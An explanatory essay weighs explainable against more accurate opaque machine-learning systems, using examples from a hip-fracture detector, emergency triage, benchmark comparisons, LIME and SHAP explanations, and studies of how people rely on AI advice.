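# Choosing between explainable and more accurate opaque AI systems, and weighing rare catastrophic failures

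## The choice between an explainable system and a more accurate opaque one

A machine-learning system derives its rules from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Hospitals use these systems to read scans, employers use them to sift job applications, and courts use them to estimate who will reoffend. People can trace the steps some of these systems take from the facts of a case to the output, but other systems are opaque, meaning that nobody can trace those steps, including the engineers who built them. On certain tasks the opaque systems make fewer mistakes, so anyone who buys, approves or regulates a system may have to choose between greater accuracy and reasons that people can check.

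On 20 February 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked his Twitter followers to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of its patients but can't explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%. "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?" he wrote. In an exchange recorded in *All Boxes Are Black*, Peter Wang, the chief executive of the software company Anaconda, replied that medicine already relies on black boxes, since everyone who takes a pill accepts a risk of complications for a chance of a cure. If the two cure rates were all that anyone could know, the AI surgeon would be the better choice. Even *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, an essay critical of Hinton's question, agrees.

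A year earlier, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry had faced nearly the same choice, as van der Veer, Riste and colleagues report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). Over five days, the 36 jurors heard expert witnesses and then voted on much the same three systems for each of four uses. The least accurate system did worse than a human expert and explained its decisions fully, the middle one matched the expert and explained them partially, and the most accurate beat the expert but gave no explanation. 31 jurors chose the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes and 33 chose it for matching donated kidneys to patients, but only 9 chose it for screening job applicants and 8 for a criminal justice case. The organisers set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, so the votes are evidence of what people want, not of what real systems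 can do.

### What two cure rates leave out

The AI researcher Kate Crawford answered Hinton by asking about the 10% whom the AI surgeon does not cure. If the AI learned from data with too many white men and does consistently worse for women and Black patients, a patient needs to know more than its average cure rate before choosing.

It also matters whether the two surgeons fail the same patients. If the AI fails 10 patients in 100 and the human fails 20, the 10 may all be among the 20, because the severity of the cancer determines the outcome whoever operates. The AI is then at least as good for everybody. But the AI may instead fail on tumours unlike those in its training data while the human fails on small ones, a possibility that *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* discusses. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, both surgeons would fail only about 2 patients in 100 (10%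 of 20%). A hospital that could tell in advance which surgeon would cure each patient could then approach a 98% cure rate by using both. Hinton's 80% is presumably also an average over many surgical teams, some of which may do better than 90%, and some of which may owe their good figures to picking easy cases.

Hinton's question has only two outcomes, cured and not cured, so a tumour that returns after five years counts the same as a death on the operating table. If most of the AI's 10 failures were deaths in surgery and most of the human's 20 were late recurrences, many patients would choose the human, and it would be hard to call them unreasonable.

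Finally, neither surgeon in the question can turn a patient away. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, thinks a surgical robot should come with warnings about when not to use it, as medicines do for pregnant women and people with high blood pressure. In *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* ("A misleading dichotomy and an ethical paradox", 2021), he also objects to having only two options, because he would rather have a human surgeon with AI support. Hinton has since moved some way toward this view on a related matter. In 2016 he said hospitals could stop training radiologists, but according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he now accepts that AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate instead of replacing them.

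### The terms, and a hip-fracture detector

An *opaque system*, or black box, produces outputs that people cannot trace to reasons they understand. One example is a detector of broken hips that Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tested unusually thoroughly in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*. The detector is a 172-layer neural network trained on 45,786 X-ray images. It gives each hip a score, but nobody can tell from its internal settings why one hip scores higher than another.

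An *interpretable model* is one built so that a person can follow how it reaches each output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge can check a prediction against the defendant's file in a minute and see everything the model ignores.

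An *explainable system* is either an interpretable model or an opaque system with a *post hoc explanation*, which is an account of the system's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Their maps tended to colour the inner edge of the neck of the thigh bone, where radiologists also look, but often left the outer edge uncoloured even where a fracture line crossed it and the detector had correctly found the fracture.

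Hinton's human surgeon is less interpretable than one might expect. A surgeon can say why she cut where she did, but Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) point out in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* that experts' explanations often do not match the process that led to their judgments. Her account is closer to a saliency map than to Rudin's list of rules. People disagree about how much explainability should count. Rudin wants interpretable models in place of black boxes wherever the stakes are high, while Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor of medicine, holds in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021) that judicious testing should be enough in medicine.

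*Accuracy*, in the plain sense, is the share of cases a system gets right. On 400 test hips, half of them broken, the detector was right about 390, or 97.5%. Medical researchers usually split this figure into sensitivity, the share of real fractures caught (95.5% for the detector), and specificity, the share of healthy hips cleared (99.5%). Both were higher than any doctor's in the study. Researchers also report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen broken hip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The detector's AUC was 0.994, against 0.969 for five radiologists. That comparison slightly favours the detector, because the researchers counted a radiologist's "likely fracture" as a miss. When they counted all such doubtful answers as fractures, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985.

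An *ordinary error* is a mistake whose harm is limited and of an expected kind, such as a small wrist fracture that a doctor misses on the first X-ray and a colleague finds a week later. Such errors are common. Misdiagnosed fractures occur in roughly 1% of emergency visits, according to *Assessment of a deep-learning system for fracture detection in musculoskeletal radiographs*. A *catastrophic failure* is a rare mistake whose harm is many times greater and often irreversible, such as when a doctor sends home a patient whose chest pain comes from a tearing aorta, and the patient dies that night. Anyone counting either kind must first decide where to draw the line between them, and some cases fall close to it, such as a missed hip fracture in an 85-year-old, because delayed diagnosis is associated with higher mortality.

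The detector's high average hid some strange mistakes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined its ten errors and noticed that several involved hips with abnormal bone, for example from Paget's disease. The detector got three of the six such hips in the test set wrong, compared with 2.5% of all hips. Six cases are far too few for a reliable error rate, but the researchers only wanted to find out which kinds of cases to investigate. The detector also missed a badly displaced fracture, which they call an "inhuman error". Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues had already named the general problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). Hidden stratification means that the data contain unlabelled groups of cases, and a system can do much worse on one of them without any visible effect on the average. They found differences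 in performance of up to 20% on clinically important groups. Checking results by age and sex will not always find such groups, because clinically important failures do not always match the patient details that developers have (*Beyond Metadata*, 2026).

*Calibration* is agreement between a system's stated confidence and the share of its answers that turn out correct. If a well-calibrated system gives each of 100 patients a 90% chance of having a fracture, about 90 of them have one. A system can rank patients well by risk and still be badly calibrated, for instance if every probability it gives is half the true value.

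*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases developers used to build and test a system and the cases it is later used on. The detector was trained on patients in Adelaide. When the researchers tried it on 81 hip images from Stanford, in California, its sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, missing 10 of 40 fractures. Its AUC barely changed, at 0.980, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The detector reports a fracture only when a score passes a fixed threshold, here 0.62, and a quarter of the broken hips at Stanford scored below it, though mostly still above the healthy ones. The researchers raised sensitivity to 97.4% by lowering the threshold to 0.0001, which also produced more false alarms. They could do so because they already knew which of the Stanford hips had fractures. In their judgment, a hospital that relied on the published AUC and kept the old threshold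 would have had a clinically unusable system.

The developers did at least screen out some cases the detector cannot handle, using other programs to identify and set aside images of hips with metal implants. In the Adelaide data, these programs excluded 18,981 of 69,344 hips, or 27%. The detector's accuracy figures all describe the hips that were left, and someone else has to read the excluded images.

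### Two systems for an emergency department

A hypothetical hospital is choosing between two systems, one opaque and one interpretable, to help decide which emergency patients can go home. The systems' ordinary errors include keeping a healthy patient overnight, or sending home someone with an infection who comes back the next day for antibiotics. In a catastrophic failure, the patient goes home and dies or is permanently disabled by something the hospital could have treated.

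| Per 100,000 decisions | Opaque system | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Catastrophic failures | 20 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 94.0% |

The *accuracy gap* is the difference in measured performance between the best opaque system and the best interpretable model for a task. Here it is 2 percentage points in favour of the opaque system. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would buy the opaque system, whose 20 catastrophic failures lower its accuracy by only 0.02 of a percentage point. Its accuracy would still round to 96.0% with none of these failures or twice as many. Buying the interpretable model instead would mean 2,000 more ordinary errors but 15 fewer deaths or permanent disabilities in every 100,000 decisions.

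The claim that the interpretable model has fewer catastrophic failures is an assumption, and it may be false in a real case. It could be true because a doctor who can read the rules may notice that one of them would send home a patient with obvious warning signs, and have it changed before anyone is harmed. But a model short enough to read has to leave out most of the patient's record, possibly including the rare combination of symptoms that points to a torn aorta. An opaque system that uses the whole record might catch that combination. If the two catastrophe counts were swapped, the opaque system would be better on every line of the table, and the hospital would need another reason to prefer the interpretable one, such as a duty to explain its decisions to patients.

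The hospital, or anyone else in its position, needs to answer several questions in order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones. How large is the accuracy gap on its own cases? Do explanations improve its staff's final decisions? Does it owe reasons to the people affected, whatever the error rates? How often does each system fail catastrophically, and how certain is that estimate? How many ordinary errors should it accept to avoid one catastrophe? Can the system hand over the cases it is likely to get wrong, and is someone available to take them? Is the risk that remains, the *residual risk*, low enough for this use?

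## Measuring whether explainability costs accuracy

In the hospital example, the interpretable model was 2 percentage points less accurate than the opaque system. Many people who build machine-learning systems assume that some such loss is unavoidable, which Rudin calls a myth, at least for structured data. Structured data means tables in which each row is a case and each column holds a fact with a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. On such data, she writes, there is often no significant difference between complex methods and much simpler ones once the columns are well prepared. She allows that some high-stakes task may need a black box, but she had not met one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and lending.

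Rudin's best example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using cable records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by using the results of interpretable models to find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, then correcting the data and starting again. The most accurate models at the end were simple ones with few inputs. Rudin concludes that interpretability can raise accuracy, because people can improve a model when they see what it is doing.

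Another of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. It needs more than 130 facts about a defendant, yet her three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences do about equally well on data from Broward County, Florida. This result is a good reason not to pay for COMPAS, but it is little evidence of how well the best opaque machine-learning system could do with the same records. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin herself thinks it would count as interpretable if the company published it. However, she also cites studies in which standard machine learning had no clear advantage at predicting reoffending.

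Rudin therefore proposes a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker version might achieve more in practice, because a company could easily escape the first rule by not looking for an interpretable model. Rudin does not specify how close two results must be to count as the same, and the first rule does not cover cases where the interpretable model is slightly worse.

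### Generalised additive models

Much of the hope for accurate interpretable models rests on the *generalised additive model*, which has one curve for each input and adds up the values it reads off the curves. For a yes-or-no outcome the formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

where p is the probability of the outcome, b is a fixed starting value, x₁ to xₖ are the inputs, and each f is a curve learned from the data. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which lets the sum take any value while p stays between 0 and 1.

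Suppose the hospital uses such a model to predict whether an emergency patient will get dangerously worse, and the starting value is −4. The patient is 80, which adds 1.2 according to the age curve. Her very low blood pressure adds 1.5, and her fast pulse adds 0.8. The total is −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 38%. Her doctor can see that blood pressure contributed most, and can also check whether the shape of the whole blood pressure curve makes medical sense. Researchers found a dangerous pattern in a pneumonia risk model this way.

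An ordinary linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A curve can show that both very low and very high blood pressure are dangerous, which a straight line cannot. The *explainable boosting machine*, a widely used modern version, builds its curves from many tiny decision trees that each use one input, so the curves can have sudden steps as well as smooth bends. It then adds terms for selected pairs of inputs, and a person can view each term as a coloured grid.

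The usual opaque competitor for tabular data is an ensemble of decision trees, such as a random forest or a set of boosted trees. Each tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, and the system combines hundreds or thousands of them. An ensemble can beat a linear model because it captures bends and steps in an input's effect, as well as interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. An additive model with pair terms also captures bends, steps and interactions between two inputs, but it misses interactions among three or more. The ensemble will be barely more accurate than the additive model if those larger interactions matter little, or if the data contain too few examples to learn them from. When they matter a lot, as they may for a torn aorta, the additive model will miss something important.

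These models can also be hard to read. One with 8 inputs has 8 curves, which a doctor can study quickly, but one with 200 inputs may have 200 curves and dozens of grids. Few people could keep all of those in mind, even though each one is clear.

### The Rashomon argument

There is also a theoretical reason to expect that good simple models exist. The statistician Leo Breiman often saw very different models fit the same data about equally well. In 2001 he named this after *Rashomon*, the Akira Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same killing. Rudin and others have since used his observation to argue for interpretable models.

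Noise is variation in the outcome that the recorded facts cannot explain. Two patients may have the same age, pulse and blood pressure, yet only one gets worse. No model given only those three facts can be right about both.

Noise also shrinks the differences in accuracy between models. Suppose that chance reverses the outcome in a share r of cases, regardless of what any model predicts. A model that would have had accuracy a now has accuracy a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r, which equals r + a(1 − 2r), so the difference between any two models is multiplied by 1 − 2r. If r is 25%, a model that would have scored 90% scores 70%, and one that would have scored 86% scores 68%, which reduces the gap from 4 points to 2.

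The *Rashomon set* contains every model whose error is within a small tolerance of the best model's error. With a tolerance of 2 points, the weaker model in the example is in the set only when there is noise. The set grows as the task gets noisier. If it contains a great many different models, at least one is probably simple enough to read.

That last step is a judgment of likelihood, and it can fail. For example, suppose an alarm sounds whenever an odd number of ten switches are on. A rule that uses only nine of the switches predicts the alarm no better than a coin toss, so every accurate model must use all ten, however many such models there are. Real tabular data is rarely this awkward. The argument is also weak when the data has little noise. Most photographs of dogs are unmistakable, for instance, so a better model can keep its whole advantage. More data can also weaken the argument,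 because a complex model trained on millions of cases is less likely to fit chance patterns.

Finding a good simple model can be hard even when one exists. Rudin minimises the share of errors plus a penalty, λ, for each rule in the model. If λ is 0.01, the model gets an extra rule only if that rule cuts the error rate by at least 1 percentage point. Checking every possible list of rules could take until the end of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset. An algorithm that rules out most lists in advance found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute, though it may not work as well on harder problems.

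It also matters how large an accuracy difference counts as "about equally good". A tolerance of 2 points is as large as the hospital's whole accuracy gap. Two models in the same Rashomon set can still differ in their catastrophic failures.

### Comparisons up to the arrival of foundation models

Several groups have run experiments to test whether explainable models are less accurate. *It's Just Not That Simple*, a 2022 study by Andrew Bell and colleagues, found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability in two public-policy tasks. The study measured explainability by testing how well people understood the models, and people understood the supposedly interpretable ones no better than the others. This complicates the arguments on both sides, since a model with a simple structure may still confuse the people who use it.

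Researchers at INSEAD and the University of Antwerp ran a much larger comparison on nearly 100 benchmark datasets, covering tasks such as pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy prediction. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, a more explainable model did as well as the opaque ones on almost 70% of the datasets. Their standard for explainable was strict, roughly a small decision tree or a linear model that a person can take in at once. The simpler model was less accurate on the other 30% or so, and nobody can assume that their task belongs to the 70%.

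Generalised additive models are more flexible than small trees, so they should perform better. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 datasets. They searched widely for good settings for each model and tested it on several splits of the data, which took 68,500 runs. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data, though there could still be a gap on some of the 20 datasets.

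### Images, text and tabular foundation models

Nobody seriously proposes a generalised additive model for X-rays. It would need a curve for each pixel, and the brightness of one pixel doesn't indicate whether a hip is broken, because a fracture can appear anywhere in the image and is visible only as a pattern across many pixels. A single letter in a text is equally uninformative. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks brought large gains in computer vision, but she thinks designers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy, for instance by having a network compare a new image with stored cases. INSEAD Knowledge says a black box may sometimes be the only feasible option for tasks such as face detection, image-based diagnosis and generative AI.

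Tabular foundation models have weakened the argument that most high-stakes decisions about people use tables, where opaque models are only slightly more accurate than explainable ones. Developers train these large neural networks in advance on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. A user then gives the model a table of past cases with known outcomes, along with new cases, and it predicts the new outcomes without further training. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), from Prior Labs, the German company behind the best-known series of these models, describes a version with 220 million internal settings that can handle a million rows. These models are opaque for now. According to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), researchers are starting to find some structure inside such networks but still have a very limited understanding of how they reach their predictions.

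These models usually beat boosted trees, which had been the strongest method on tabular data for years. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical gain at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. Both methods are opaque, however, and Prior Labs' main results tables for its new model do not include an interpretable method.

A public benchmark allows a direct comparison of explainable and opaque models. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, reviewed 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent realistic prediction tasks. They tested each method that needs tuning with its default settings and 200 random ones, and for the explainable boosting machine they used a range of settings supplied by its developers. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, print a later version of the leaderboard with 99 entries, including TabPFN-3.5 and the explainable boosting machine. They make a rival foundation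 model that ranks below TabPFN-3.5, so they had no obvious motive to overstate TabPFN-3.5's accuracy.

The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means a method should win about 10 comparisons out of 11. The table below gives the ratings and the win rates they imply against the explainable boosting machine. The last column shows the average percentage by which error would fall if the best method on each dataset replaced the method in that row. LightGBM is a popular boosted-tree method. TabPFN-3.5 ran with its default settings, while all other entries are tuned and combine several versions of the method.

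| Method | Kind | Elo | Expected wins against the boosting machine | Error the best method would remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | opaque | 1,859 | 97% | 7.6% |
| LightGBM | opaque | 1,411 | 71% | 17.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine | interpretable | 1,254 | – | 20.6% |
| Random forest | opaque | 1,173 | 39% | 22.7% |
| Linear model | interpretable | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

The explainable boosting machine holds up fairly well against the opaque methods that were standard when Rudin wrote. It beats random forests more often than not. It loses to LightGBM in about seven comparisons out of ten, but the last column suggests that LightGBM's error is only about 4% lower. TabPFN-3.5 wins nearly every time, and its error is very roughly 14% lower. Both percentages are estimates from averages. For yes-or-no outcomes, the benchmark measures error as 1 minus the AUC, so if the boosting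 machine's AUC is 0.900 on some task, LightGBM's would be about 0.904 and TabPFN-3.5's about 0.914. The gap is now very consistent but still small on many tasks, and whether it matters depends on how serious the errors are.

An interpretable model with a single set of curves to read may be a little less accurate than the score in the table implies. Erickson and colleagues usually average eight copies of a method, each fitted to a different part of the data, and the table entry also combines several settings.

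Rudin could fairly object that the benchmark leaves out the main advantage of interpretable models, which is that they help a team improve its data. Erickson and colleagues fix each dataset in advance, so no one can redesign the columns after seeing the first results, the way Rudin's team did in New York. They acknowledge that such work could change the ranking. But this may not be enough to support her conclusion, because a team that has cleaned up its data with an interpretable model can then give the same data to an opaque system. The New York project shows that an interpretable model is valuable during development, but not that it should make the final predictions.

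A better reason for caution is that benchmark averages are a weak guide to performance on a particular task. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares an earlier version, TabPFN-3, with XGBoost, another kind of boosted trees, on medical data. TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher on a diabetes dataset (0.842 against 0.828), but both scores varied by more than 0.02, so the lead may be luck. It scored clearly lower on two large collections of intensive-care records (0.792 against 0.819 and 0.759 against 0.792). A hospital that bought the newest foundation model because of its average score could therefore get worse predictions than ordinary boosted trees would give, and an explainable boosting machine can sometimes match those trees.

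### How to measure the gap for one task

Anyone making this choice should therefore measure the accuracy gap on their own cases. INSEAD Knowledge recommends building a simple model first and using it as the standard an opaque system has to beat.

A fair comparison puts the same effort into the interpretable model and the opaque one. In the leaderboard that Cheng and colleagues print, LightGBM, an opaque model, is rated 1,184 with its default settings, below a tuned explainable boosting machine at 1,220. When several tuned versions are combined, LightGBM reaches 1,411, while the boosting machine with default settings is rated 1,192. A salesperson or a campaigner could therefore make either model win by tuning only that one. The hospital should give both models the same data and a comparable budget, and choose their settings on cases that it doesn't use for the final test. It should also let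 the people building the interpretable model inspect the results and correct the data, since Rudin expects the gains to come from this process, and then use the corrected data for both models.

The hospital then needs a confidence interval for the difference in accuracy, and it should test both systems on the same patients so that it can count the cases where only one is right. Suppose that among 5,000 patients, only the opaque system is right in 250 cases and only the interpretable model is right in 150. The opaque system is then more accurate by 100 cases in 5,000, or 2 percentage points. If b and c are the two counts and n is the number of patients, the standard error of this gap is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. Here it is 0.4 points, so the 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from 1.2 to 2.8 points. With only 500 patients and the same proportions, the interval would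 run from −0.5 to 4.5 points, and the hospital would not know which system is more accurate.

This matters for Rudin's rule because a small test will nearly always find "no significant difference", which a careless reader may take to mean that the two models are equally accurate. It is better to decide before the test what gap is too small to matter, say half a point. If the whole interval lies below that, the interpretable model is as good for practical purposes and the rule applies. If the whole interval lies above it, the gap is large enough to matter. If the interval includes half a point, the hospital needs more cases. In this example, narrowing the interval to half a point either way would take about 12,000 patients.

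The interval accounts only for chance differences in which patients were in the test set. Training can also turn out better or worse by chance, so the hospital should repeat the whole comparison on different splits of the data. Erickson and colleagues fit and test each method 30 times on their smallest datasets and 9 times on the rest. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that TabPFN scored 0.026 higher than XGBoost on average across 49 datasets, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.047. That interval is for the average difference across datasets, so the hospital should not use it to predict the difference on its own data.

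The next step is to test both systems on outside data, from another hospital and a later year. The hip-fracture detector missed far more fractures in California than in Adelaide, and Rudin describes a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays, which identifies the type of machine rather than the disease. Using that word would improve the network's score on images from the same hospital. Most benchmarks would also miss this kind of problem. TabArena deliberately includes only tasks where a random split of the cases is appropriate. Prior Labs found that when the test cases came from a new group or a later period, carefully tuned ordinary neural networks still did better overall than TabPFN-3.5, though TabPFN-3.5 matched them on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Interpretable models can fail on outside data too, so the accuracy of both systems should be compared on that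 data.

Finally, the interpretable model takes more work. TabPFN-3.5 needs a couple of seconds of computing per 1,000 past cases and almost no expertise. An interpretable model may need analysts who know how to build one, which many organisations lack, and doctors willing to review and debate its curves. Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions this labour costs less than a flawed model. That is often plausible when the model makes many decisions. If it takes £80,000 of staff time to build and then handles 500,000 patients, the cost is 16 pence per patient. A small clinic with 2,000 patients would pay £40 each and might reasonably decide otherwise. The opaque system also has costs, such as monitoring and licences. Prior Labs lets anyone evaluate TabPFN-3.5 for free, but the free licence excludes "competitive benchmarking for procurement decisions", so a hospital may need a commercial licence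 to compare it with an interpretable model.

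## Testing whether explanations improve the final decision

If the opaque system is more accurate on the hospital's own patients, the hospital could buy it and attach a post hoc explanation to each output. A doctor who sees why the system would send a patient home might then notice when the reason is bad. This works only if the explanation matches what the system does and doctors who see it make better final decisions. Doctors may find an accurate explanation too complicated to use, or may be persuaded by a false one.

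### How LIME and SHAP explain a prediction

LIME and SHAP are two widely used explanation methods. For a single case, both give each input a number showing how much it raised or lowered the prediction.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model around one case. For an emergency patient, the software makes perhaps 1,000 altered copies of her record, with somewhat different ages, pulses and blood pressures, and runs the opaque system on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the resulting predictions, giving the most weight to the copies that are most like the real patient. In symbols, it chooses the coefficients b₀ to bₖ that minimise

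Σ wᵢ (f(zᵢ) − b₀ − b₁zᵢ₁ − … − bₖzᵢₖ)²

where f(zᵢ) is the system's prediction for copy i, zᵢ₁ to zᵢₖ are that copy's inputs, and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose the coefficient for age is 0.5 percentage points of risk per year. If the patient is 80 and the average patient is 50, her age accounts for 0.5 × 30 = 15 points of her risk. The linear model only has to be right about patients like her, although the figure of 15 points already assumes that the same slope holds all the way down to age 50.

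SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes the difference between this patient's prediction and the system's average prediction, and divides it among her inputs. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose the average predicted risk is 10% and hers is 40%. Her low blood pressure alone would raise the prediction to 20%, her age alone to 15%, and the two together to 40%. If blood pressure is added first, it adds 10 points and age adds the other 20. If age is added first, it adds 5 points and blood pressure adds 25. SHAP averages each input's contribution over the possible orders, which gives 17.5 points to blood pressure and 12.5 to age.

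The two numbers add up to the 30 points that needed explaining. But low blood pressure and old age together add 15 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits those 15 points equally between them. A doctor who reads "age: 12.5 points" could easily think that the system would add 12.5 points for any 80-year-old, when it would add only 5 for one with normal blood pressure.

### Whether the explanation matches the system

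Rudin thinks post hoc explanations must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation matched the system in every case, the hospital could replace the system with the explanation, which would then be an interpretable model. An explanation that agrees with the system 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the doctor does not know which cases those are.

Rudin also argues that an explanation can reproduce a system's outputs but misstate how the system reached them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores from COMPAS, the rearrest tool, and then claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS may have used only those two. The explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could then match the scores well while misstating how COMPAS calculated them.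 Rudin would rather call such explanations "summaries of predictions".

SHAP avoids the simplest form of the 90% problem because its contributions always add up to the system's actual prediction. But Selbæk and Hammer (2026) point out in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that completely made-up contributions could add up to the same total.

The reasons can also depend on which accurate model an organisation uses. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula with four inputs, trained several opaque models with low error, and ran SHAP on each. In the true formula, the share of available credit in use mattered slightly more than missed payments (25 points against 24, on average). For one neural network, SHAP ranked missed payments higher (25.4 against 22.6). This is weak evidence against SHAP,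 which may have described each model correctly, since the models differed. But it is a problem for a lender who tells applicants what to change, because another model that is about as accurate would have led to different advice for some of them.

Selbæk and Hammer measured how much of a system an explanation conveys by turning explanations back into predictors. They computed SHAP values for many cases and averaged them at each level of each input to get a curve for that input. They then predicted new cases by reading values off the curves and adding them up. They did the same with LIME. They fitted only an overall level at this stage, so a good score had to come from the explanations. The study used 13 real datasets and four kinds of opaque model. The table shows how well each method predicted actual outcomes, measured by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5.

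| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Opaque models, average of four kinds | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Sum of SHAP curves | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Sum of LIME curves | 0.845 |

According to the paper, these results are some evidence against Rudin's view. The opaque models were more accurate than the additive one, and the SHAP curves carried nearly as much information about the task as the additive model did. An organisation could therefore keep the opaque system's accuracy and lose little of what an interpretable model would have shown.

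This is a fair point about how much SHAP can convey, but Rudin has the good reply that the additive model's curves are its whole calculation, so a doctor who has read them knows everything the model does. The SHAP curves describe a system that scores 0.917, but they lack 0.022 of that score, mostly from interactions between inputs, which single-input curves cannot show. When Selbæk and Hammer compared the curves with the systems' own predictions instead of the outcomes, SHAP accounted for about 80% of the variation and LIME for 54%. LIME's slopes tend to be too small, and rescaling them raised its figure to 76%. The missing part may well include the rare combination of symptoms that made the opaque system worth buying. The comparison also used an additive model without pair terms, so an explainable boosting machine might have closed some of the accuracy gap.

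Buyers should be careful with scores for explanation quality. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by adding noise or shuffling the curves, then checked whether common quality measures detected the damage. Two of them, complexity and sparseness, gave the damaged version a better score about two times in three. Both measure how concentrated an explanation is on a few inputs, which a wrong explanation can be too. Selbæk and Hammer's own measure did detect the damage, but they acknowledge that it cannot detect whether people understand an explanation. An explanation spread across forty inputs could score well and still be useless to a doctor.

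### What people do with a system's advice

People can *over-rely* on advice, by following wrong advice when they would have been right without it, or *under-rely* on it, by ignoring correct advice when their own answer was wrong. Researchers can count both errors if participants answer once before they see the advice and once after.

Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ran such an experiment with hotel reviews, some genuine and some written by people paid to fake them. Participants earned 12 cents per correct answer. One group of 100 people judged 16 reviews, saw an AI's verdict on each without any explanation, and could then change their answers. The AI was right 86% of the time. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) reports that the group was right 55.5% of the time before the advice and 53.9% after it, and that when people disagreed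 with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Buijsman blames the poor result on under-reliance on the AI, as part of a wider argument that a system's accuracy cannot be all that matters.

The experiment's design suggests instead that participants were right to be sceptical, and that their real problem was telling good advice from bad. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on exactly half of them. Anyone who always followed it would have scored 50%. If participants switched in 28% of disagreements regardless of whether the AI was right, they would have lost 28% of their initial 5.5-point lead over it, or about 1.5 points, and ended at 54.0%, almost exactly their actual score.

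Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), studied professionals in a more realistic setting. He hired 181 recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick candidates for a job that needed mathematics. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave the recruiters a perfect AI, a good one (right 85% of the time), a worse one (75%) or none, and told them which kind they had. Recruiters with the good AI made less accurate decisions than those with the worse one. They also spent less time on each application and were more likely to pick the candidate the AI recommended.

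A simplified version of Dell'Acqua's model shows how this can happen. A recruiter who reads an application carefully always judges it correctly, but doing so takes effort C, measured on the same scale as the chance of being right. A recruiter who follows the AI saves the effort and is right as often as the AI is. Careful reading is therefore worthwhile only if the AI's chance of being wrong is greater than C. If C is 0.2, a recruiter with the 75% accurate AI reads everything and makes no mistakes, while one with the 85% accurate AI stops reading and gets 15% wrong. Dell'Acqua made the unrealistic assumption that careful readers are always right to keep the mathematics simple, but the basic conflict remains without it.

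Dell'Acqua did not vary explanations, but his model suggests when they should help. People check more often when an explanation makes the advice quicker to check, which lowers C, and less often when it only makes the advice look more certain.

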